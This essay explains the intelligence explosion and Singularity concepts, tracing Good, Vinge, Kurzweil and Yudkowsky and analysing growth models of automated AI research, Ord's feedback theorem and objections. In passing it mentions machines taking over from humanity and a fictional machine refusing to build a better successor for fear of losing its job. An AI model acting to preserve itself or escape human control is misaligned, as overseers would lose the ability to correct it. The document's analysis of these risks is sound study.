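# The Intelligence Explosion and the Positive Singularity as a Goal for Research Funding

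## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is the Singularity?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research. People build a system good enough at AI research to help build a better one. The better system does the same work faster or better still, and as this repeats, years of advances arrive within months or less. The Singularity is a larger historical event, the passage to a world that contains intelligence far beyond the human level. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion about both.

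From about 2000, a small group of researchers and donors argued that this transition could go very well or very badly, and that research done long beforehand could improve the odds. They called the good outcome a positive Singularity. A negative one would mean human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what people value. One man had already expressed both the hope and the fear in the 1950s.

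### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a British statistician who, as Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) recounts, broke codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and helped to found modern Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that updates beliefs as evidence comes in. The passage that everyone cites comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper mostly about neural networks, memory and meaning. The argument itself takes up a few sentences. With one missing step filled in, it runs like this:

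1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. If people designed it in the first place, it can design something better than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer still, and the step repeats.

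Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make.

The argument depends mostly on the definition. It also requires someone to build the first machine, but doesn't show that anyone can. Step 4 rests on the unstated assumption that each improvement can be made about as quickly as the one before. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get more intelligent, improvement continues but slows down, and there is no explosion. Good wrote "unquestionably" at this point without giving a reason, and later writers used growth equations to specify the condition for an explosion.

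Good also says that people can stop inventing only if the machine is "docile" enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Readers often never see this condition. The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005), for example, uses the passage as an epigraph in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, but ends the quotation with a full stop just before the condition. The condition deserves attention because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and trust its advice before they could check it.

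Good (1959) had been blunter six years earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture given at IBM. He imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that people could use to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need a job. Whether this led to a Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good also thought the change would be abrupt, since no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a critical size. He therefore considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt, an argument very like the later case for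 early funding.

In the 1965 paper, Good cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that backers would invest more than a thousandth of one keynes to build it, and expected even that to be hard to raise before the machine existed.

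He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He opened the paper with a sentence that now seems strange: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He did little to defend it beyond remarking that such machines might solve problems made by "microbes and men" and would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

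Good later stopped believing this, according to the documentary filmmaker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. When Good received a Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a biographical note in the third person but never read it out. His long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. Barrat quotes it as saying that Good "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The evidence is Barrat's transcription of a document that hardly anyone had seen, but other details support it. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists the 1998 award, and the note repeats a phrase about the "deus ex machina" from the 1965 paper. Barrat's report is therefore probably sound, though "suspects" is a mild word. Good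 had known of the danger since at least 1959, when he wrote about extermination, and by 1998 he had changed his estimate of which outcome was more likely.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and the word "Singularity"

Good did not use the word "Singularity." It entered the subject through the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to him, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology speeding up toward some "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was the arrival of minds greater than human ones, without which there would be a glut of technical riches but no Singularity.

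Vinge listed several ways such minds might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might grow very close, or biologists might improve the human brain. He expected a break in history by analogy with evolution. Animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection does, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those experiments faster still would surpass us roughly as we surpass animals, and would create more intelligent minds ever more quickly. At that point, Vinge wrote, our models of the world stop working. He noted that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had already begun to run into "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if the event came before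 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge admired Good's argument but thought it too reassuring. In his view, a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Kurzweil used the same word for something more gradual and more hopeful. His Singularity is a future period in which technology changes so fast, and has such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributed this to a general tendency of technology to build on itself, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At the pace of the year 2000, the twentieth century's progress would have taken about twenty years, and the twenty-first century's would take about 20,000. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, notes that he gave 2045 as the year of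 the Singularity. He expected people to merge with their machines and insisted that the result would still be human. He acknowledged that the same powers would also amplify our destructive inclinations.

Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil was predicting that anything would become infinite, although the word "singularity" suggests it. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because it grows past every finite limit. Kurzweil's example is one divided by a number that approaches zero. Steady doubling, however long it continues, gives a finite figure at every date, and Kurzweil accordingly granted that his growth rates stay finite and only look vertical to an unenhanced human being. Vinge (2005), in a talk for the meeting Accelerating Change, explained that he had borrowed the word for the loss of regularity, and from physics for the idea of a place where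 the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. The objection that nothing in nature grows to infinity is fair against certain equations, but it does not apply to what either of them meant by the historical Singularity.

### Three schools

By 2007 people were using "Singularity" in so many senses that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to sort them out in *Three Major Singularity Schools*. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist who had founded the Singularity Institute, which asked donors to fund work towards a good outcome. He identified three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

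| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so we can date future inventions fairly well | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the past | Only an equally smart mind could foresee what they will do, so the future after them is unpredictable | Vinge |
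| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one other of similar size, and the climb reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it | Good, Yudkowsky himself |

Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster extends that trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of technology in 2099. The event horizon school objects that nobody can predict what such minds will do. The intelligence explosion school objects that progress will outpace the trend once those minds are doing the research.

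Yudkowsky, for example, accepts one school and sets another aside. He wrote on his website that the kind of Singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law". His argument needs only a mind able to improve minds, so he could hold his view even if chips stopped improving. Someone persuaded by Kurzweil's charts would then have to give up the forecast, because it depends on those trends continuing.

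The distinction also matters for funding, because if the strong form of the event horizon claim were true, nobody could know whether a grant made today would help or hurt, and there would be no case for making it. But the claim seems too strong. Yudkowsky illustrated it by saying that to predict the moves of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, you must play as well as it does. That is true, but a spectator who cannot guess any of its moves can still guess who will win. Vinge also did not think the Singularity was completely unpredictable. He thought it was unavoidable if it was possible, but that people were free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push starts an avalanche. He added that it may not be clear which push is the right one.

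Even the institute did not keep to this sorting. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the institute's work, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave "the Singularity" simply as later authors' name for Good's intelligence explosion, citing Kurzweil and Vinge.

### Self-improvement, takeoff and hardware

The loop at the centre of Good's argument, in which AI systems improve AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. The systems may change themselves or build successors, with or without human help. Good considered both routes. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. A laboratory whose AI writes some of the code for its next model already has a weak version of the loop,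 but this leads to an explosion only if the gains build on one another fast enough.

The usual end point is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind like ours running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, just as a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never add up to one human insight.

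Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In the 2005 talk, Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, which would last years and might have no agreed beginning or end, with a hard takeoff, which might take under 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he compared to a natural disaster that no one could plan for. A slow takeoff gives people time to notice and correct mistakes, which is roughly what Good wanted from a longer transition.

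Good wrote of giving machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers, or humanity, intend. Burden et al. define it by the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. That definition leaves open whose values the system should follow, and a machine perfectly aligned with one ruler could be disastrous for everyone else. Whether a Singularity turns out positive therefore depends on whose values are chosen as well as on the engineering.

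AI also runs on compute, the hardware and processing time used to train, test and operate it. According to figures that Burden et al. reproduce, the compute used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and roughly every ten months after that. Researchers can therefore improve AI either by finding better algorithms, data and code, which get more ability from the chips they already have, or by getting more and better chips. An explosion that came from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of hardware roughly fixed, would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

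The two routes differ greatly in speed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, which is the time it takes to train a new model, and AI will probably automate it first. Chip production has the longest delay, because it requires building new factories, and will probably be automated last. According to Forethought, a software loop too weak to cause an intelligence explosion by itself might still cause one once AI is also designing better chips.

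## How could self-improvement make AI progress accelerate?

Good's argument omits the condition that improvements must keep coming at about the same rate. Economists can state this condition mathematically. They have long studied why many fields of research need more and more people just to maintain the same rate of progress, and their equations show when a growing supply of researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

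### The growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. For AI software it takes this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, a single number for how good AI software is, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how fast and how well they work.

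The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so progress is twice as fast if λ is 1. Economists usually expect λ to be somewhat less than 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional rate of growth:

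growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If software quality doubles while the research staff stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. People can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. For example, AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, and they can't make those gains again (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

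So growth keeps slowing down if the number of researchers stays fixed. According to Jones, technology still grew exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially.

Full automation changes this because the AI systems become the researchers. Suppose the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so E doubles whenever A doubles. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant. The growth rate then becomes:

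growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up as software improves, provided that λ is larger than β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is 1, growth stays at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its supplement takes λ to be 1.40 and β to be 1.01, so r is about 1.39. When software quality doubles, new ideas become harder to find, and a laboratory needs about 1.65 times as many researchers to keep growing at the same percentage rate. But the doubling also gives it twice as many researchers, so growth speeds up. If r were 0.7, the laboratory would need about 2.7 times as many researchers and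 would get only twice as many, so growth would slow down even though machines did all the work. r is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built the modern case for a software-driven intelligence explosion on this condition in a 2025 paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed that AI already did all AI research and worked out what r would have to be for progress to accelerate. The assumption of full automation matters a great deal because, as long as people still do some essential part of the research, doubling software quality less than doubles effective labour, and the feedback is weaker than the equation implies.

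### From an equation to a date

Chan and colleagues also used the model to estimate how fast progress might accelerate. Their λ and β are averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research. For the first doubling they took 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The doublings therefore last 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. Growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

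4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | Software quality (start = 1) | Growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 16 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 17 | 512 | 11 |

At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late. The growth rate rises almost fourfold over the first 14 months, then nearly triples over the next three.

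Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if the doublings never stopped, infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has broken down by then. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, because progress must run into physical and computational limits.

Li and colleagues recall an earlier curve of this shape, a hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That day has passed and the population is still finite, because growth began to slow within a decade of the paper. A curve can fit the past very well and still predict poorly just before its mathematical singularity, where nearly all the growth it projects would occur.

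The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it does so, and therefore the 17-month figure, also depends on the difference λ − β. If both exponents were half as large, at 0.70 and 0.505, r would be the same but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is strange, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling their number should less than double the speed of progress. Tadepalli, for example, restricts λ to at most 1, which would make the acceleration slower at the same r.

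In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from better software and more hardware together, so software would have to make up for hardware that had stopped growing. They say these figures are guesses, but r above 1 could still mean a fairly short burst.

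### How many automated researchers?

The supplement also contains an estimate of how large an automated research workforce could be. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced on average about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues take this as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the workforce:

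10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

They say the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

The largest assumption is that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it had to think ten times as long about each problem, the same chips would support 2 million researchers instead of 20 million. The calculation also uses all of the company's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. And the token count measures how much the models wrote during a working day, not how much they would have to write to do an expert's day of work. The hundredfold range seems to reflect these uncertainties fairly.

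The workforce estimate is harder to reconcile with the 17-month calculation. If full automation replaced a few thousand people with 20 million equally good researchers, E would rise several thousandfold almost at once, and the growth equation would give an immediate jump in the speed of progress. The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it doesn't include this jump. Either the jump would come on top of the gradual acceleration, or something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, would limit what the researchers could do. In the second case, we could infer little about the speed of progress from the number of researchers.

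### Improvement comes in steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. A laboratory trains a model, the model helps with research, and the results go into the next model. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that improving in steps changes what kinds of explosion are possible.

Ord begins with the continuous case. Under full automation the growth equation simplifies to dA/dt = c · A^p, where c is a constant and the exponent p is 1 + λ − β. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential, and at one half A grows with the square of time. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Ord writes r for this exponent, which can mislead because it is a different quantity from the returns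 to research effort. Either one is above 1 exactly when the other is. Both are about 1.39 for the values in Chan and colleagues' example, but only because β is so close to 1 there.

No equation in this family gives faster-than-exponential growth without a mathematical singularity, but Ord shows that other equations do. If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times it spends on each small increase, which is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upward. There is a mathematical singularity only if that integral is finite. For f(A) = A · log A it is infinite, so A is finite at every date. A still grows faster than any exponential, because its growth is doubly exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

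Such an equation could arise if each researcher's contribution grew in proportion to the logarithm of the size of the research community. Kurzweil found it more plausible than a hyperbola because it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But as long as improvement is continuous, only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and Ord admits that a little duplicated effort would be enough to move the equation outside that range.

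Steps make the band much wider. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. He calls the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop the generation time. For AI, it ranges from seconds for a model to rewrite the software that gives it tools and organises its work, to months for a better training process, to decades for a new way of making chips.

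If each trip around the loop adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and, after five trips, more than three million. A is still finite after any number of trips. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity in the time the stepped version takes to go from 1 to 2.

A process that moves in steps can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many steps fit in before that date. This gives Ord's theorem. When A grows in steps, it has a mathematical singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

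1. The generation times shrink towards zero so fast that all of them together add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time.
2. A grows without bound as the number of steps increases.

The proof has three cases. If only finitely many steps happen before a date, and each adds a finite amount, A is finite on that date. If infinitely many steps happen but A never passes some ceiling, A is still finite. If both conditions hold, A passes every level before the sum of the generation times has elapsed.

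Neither condition can make up for a failure in the other. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit, and it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach ten years. There is then no mathematical singularity, however much A gains in each generation. If the times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, their total is finite, and even tiny, diminishing gains can make A infinite within that time, provided that the gains add up without limit. A mathematical singularity therefore depends far more on how quickly the generations shorten than on how much A gains in each one.

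### What a minimum generation time would do

Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of an old idea. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AIs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on. Speed therefore becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

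The idea comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), though the version there was slower. Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine inference since the 1950s, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and would halve every two once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones. In his equations, spending on machines enlarges the community of computer scientists, and the larger community brings the cost of machines down faster. The date of the mathematical singularity therefore depends on spending. Once ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain cost $100 million, spending $10 million a year would lead to infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and took it as a sign that the equations fail near that point, but he still expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in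 those years.

If every generation in Ord's version takes at least three months, growth eventually becomes ordinary exponential growth. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so after three years and nine months computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. Each later doubling takes three months, so speed then grows 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold a year at the start. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and a year later they are 512 times as fast.

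A similar floor would undermine the 17-month calculation more. By the ninth doubling in that example, software quality doubles in about 16 days, but Chan and colleagues point out that training runs can now take three months or more. If each doubling needed its own three-month run, software quality could grow at most 16-fold a year. Today's 4.5-month doublings amount to about sixfold a year, so progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast as it is now, not ten times. To reach ten times today's pace with three-month runs, each run would have to improve software quality about a hundredfold. The alternative is improvements that need no new run, such as further training of an existing model, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far that could go. Ord is doubtful about the very short loops. A model that keeps redesigning its own tools may well improve for a while, but if the model itself stays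 the same, the gains will probably run out soon.

A floor brings growth down to an exponential if each generation multiplies A by the same factor. If that factor rises from one generation to the next, growth can stay faster than exponential indefinitely. Li and colleagues studied a version of the growth equation with a fixed delay between each improvement and its use in research. The delay rules out a mathematical singularity, but if r is above 1, growth is doubly exponential in the long run, with the logarithm of A increasing by a factor of r over each delay period.

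Ord thinks a constant factor per generation is quite plausible, and on that assumption he expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. It begins with the exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI takes over more of the work, the time per generation falls from human towards machine timescales, and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, software quality approaches a ceiling and growth levels off. The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence itself, for instance at the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do. On this view, a hyperbola might describe only the second phase, though that phase could cover a large range of abilities.

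### Does it matter whether the curve reaches infinity?

An intelligence explosion needs a large acceleration but no mathematical singularity, so for most practical purposes it doesn't matter whether A becomes infinite. Ord says he is not sure whether anyone in the field expects it to, and adds that a plain speed-up could be dangerous enough. If AI only made human progress run ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, it would still bring a decade of advances every year.

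The theorem matters more for deciding what to monitor. Suppose some measure of AI ability, A, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Someone who had read only the economic models might wrongly conclude from the rising growth rate that A was heading for a mathematical singularity. Doubling times can mislead in the same way, because they depend on both the length of a generation and the gain it brings. If the gains become large enough, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays fixed. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from tasks with checkable answers.

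Even good measurements would not settle whether growth ends in a mathematical singularity, because that depends on growth's entire future course. Ord therefore counts returns above 1 over some period as limited evidence for an explosion.

Li and colleagues add chance by modeling improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as software gets better. An explosion in the mathematical sense is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but the model gives a spread of possible dates instead of a single one. That spread stays equally wide in proportion to the time remaining, however near the date comes, so even a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly could not predict the exact date.

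### What software quality leaves out

All of these results depend on what A measures, which is the models' weakest point. In most recent models, A is efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do. This makes the step from A to E easy, since twice the efficiency means twice as many copies. But it also means that the models describe an explosion of efficiency, or more precisely of labour, and not, as Ord points out, of intelligence. The researchers become more numerous or faster but no more intelligent.

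He regards this as roughly a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their time to make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better. The argument seems right if AI can already do every part of the research as well as people can. Before then it is weaker, because extra copies of a system that cannot do a task do not help with that task.

Chan and colleagues say that A ought to cover both gains in efficiency and gains in capability, meaning tasks that earlier systems could not do at all, but they find it frustrating that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. They assume that E is proportional to A in both cases, though they call this assumption potentially questionable for capability. The size of an automated workforce also depends on how efficiently models run, while the existing estimates of r for AI research come from how efficiently people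 can train them, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The model implies, implausibly, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits A into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work each unit of computing power gets done on those tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so extra output on one cannot fully make up for a shortage on another.

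In this model, an explosion requires AI both to automate more research tasks and to become more efficient at them, each fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the speed of progress. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and becomes infinitely efficient at them. People still have to do the other half, and with Tadepalli's value for how easily tasks replace one another, total research output never exceeds about six times what people would produce alone. With 90% of the tasks automated, the limit is about 370 times. If AI instead learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power is spread across more tasks, and total output cannot exceed what people and the existing AI workforce can supply between them. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations that Tadepalli ran over the plausible range of each parameter.

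The standard model could also underestimate the effect of greater intelligence. Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought to his paper that a machine with n times the processing capacity would do far more than n times as much science. Human scientists have to explain their ideas to each other in words, whereas the parts of a single large machine could share everything in full detail. If he was right, E would grow faster than A as systems became more capable, and an r estimated from efficiency alone would be too low.

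Even if people agreed to measure intelligence directly, and agreed on how to rank systems by it, they would still have to choose a numerical scale, and that choice can change the apparent shape of progress. For example, people often remark that the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of beating them. On that scale, the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so whether progress is "faster than exponential" may depend on the scale as much as on the machines.

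A mathematical singularity is more robust in this respect, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. Even so, one measure can go to infinity while another does not. In Ord's example, as a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between its failures may rise towards infinity, but the share of tasks it gets right approaches 100%, and nothing strange happens when it reaches that level.

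Ord thinks this applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system never failed at the kind of tasks in the test, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. The system might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or have few original ideas. He suggests that unlimited efficiency might also achieve less than expected in fields where there is no clear way to score an answer, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

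## What could prevent an intelligence explosion?

The growth equation already accounts for one obstacle to an intelligence explosion, which is that ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for this. The equation doesn't account for AI research also needing chips, data and time, or for parts of the research that may continue to need people. A severe enough shortage of any of these could stop the acceleration even if r were well above 1.

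### Ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. Under the singularity hypothesis, AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and many familiar kinds of growth are too slow for that. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubles every two years. Most advocates therefore assume much faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims are so implausible at the outset that they need very strong evidence, which he says their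 defenders have not produced.

He compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept to Moore's Law from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added large amounts of labour and capital while the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold.

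An intelligence explosion is possible even if research productivity falls as it did for chips. Forty-three years of Moore's Law is about 21 doublings. If research became 18 times less productive while the pace of progress stayed the same, research effort must have grown 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of the chips, so r was about 5. If better chips had supplied the researchers, progress by this measure would have accelerated despite the fall in productivity. For people alone, r would be somewhat lower, because the growing research budgets also paid for equipment. Thorstad himself notes that falling productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, and leaves open how much research machines could supply.

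The force of his demand for strong evidence also depends on the size of the claim. It has a lot of force against a predicted rise to infinity in 18 months, but less against a tenfold acceleration that lasts a year or two and then runs into limits. Such an acceleration would still count as an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had asked the more general question of how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k had stayed below 1, the reaction would have died out. It reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down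 28 minutes later. The count rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 from the undelayed neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, r determines whether AI progress accelerates, and the generation time has a large effect on how fast it does. Fermi knew enough about neutrons to calculate the threshold beforehand, but nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same for AI.

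In Yudkowsky's sketch of the debate, someone who expects a fizzle can point out that many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing power for each further improvement. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only slightly more than one copy. Yudkowsky thought an explosion more likely, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in brains don't seem to have become drastically harder to find. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He called his summary of the fossil evidence "incredibly oversimplified". Even a better summary would be weak evidence about what engineers can do, because it would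 describe natural selection. His main proposal was that each side should write down its curve of returns so that the curves could be tested against the historical record.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have since estimated r for AI software by fitting the growth equation to three subfields of AI. Their central estimates, which the 17-month calculation uses, fall between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues explain that Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in a subfield, and software quality by how efficiently systems could be trained.

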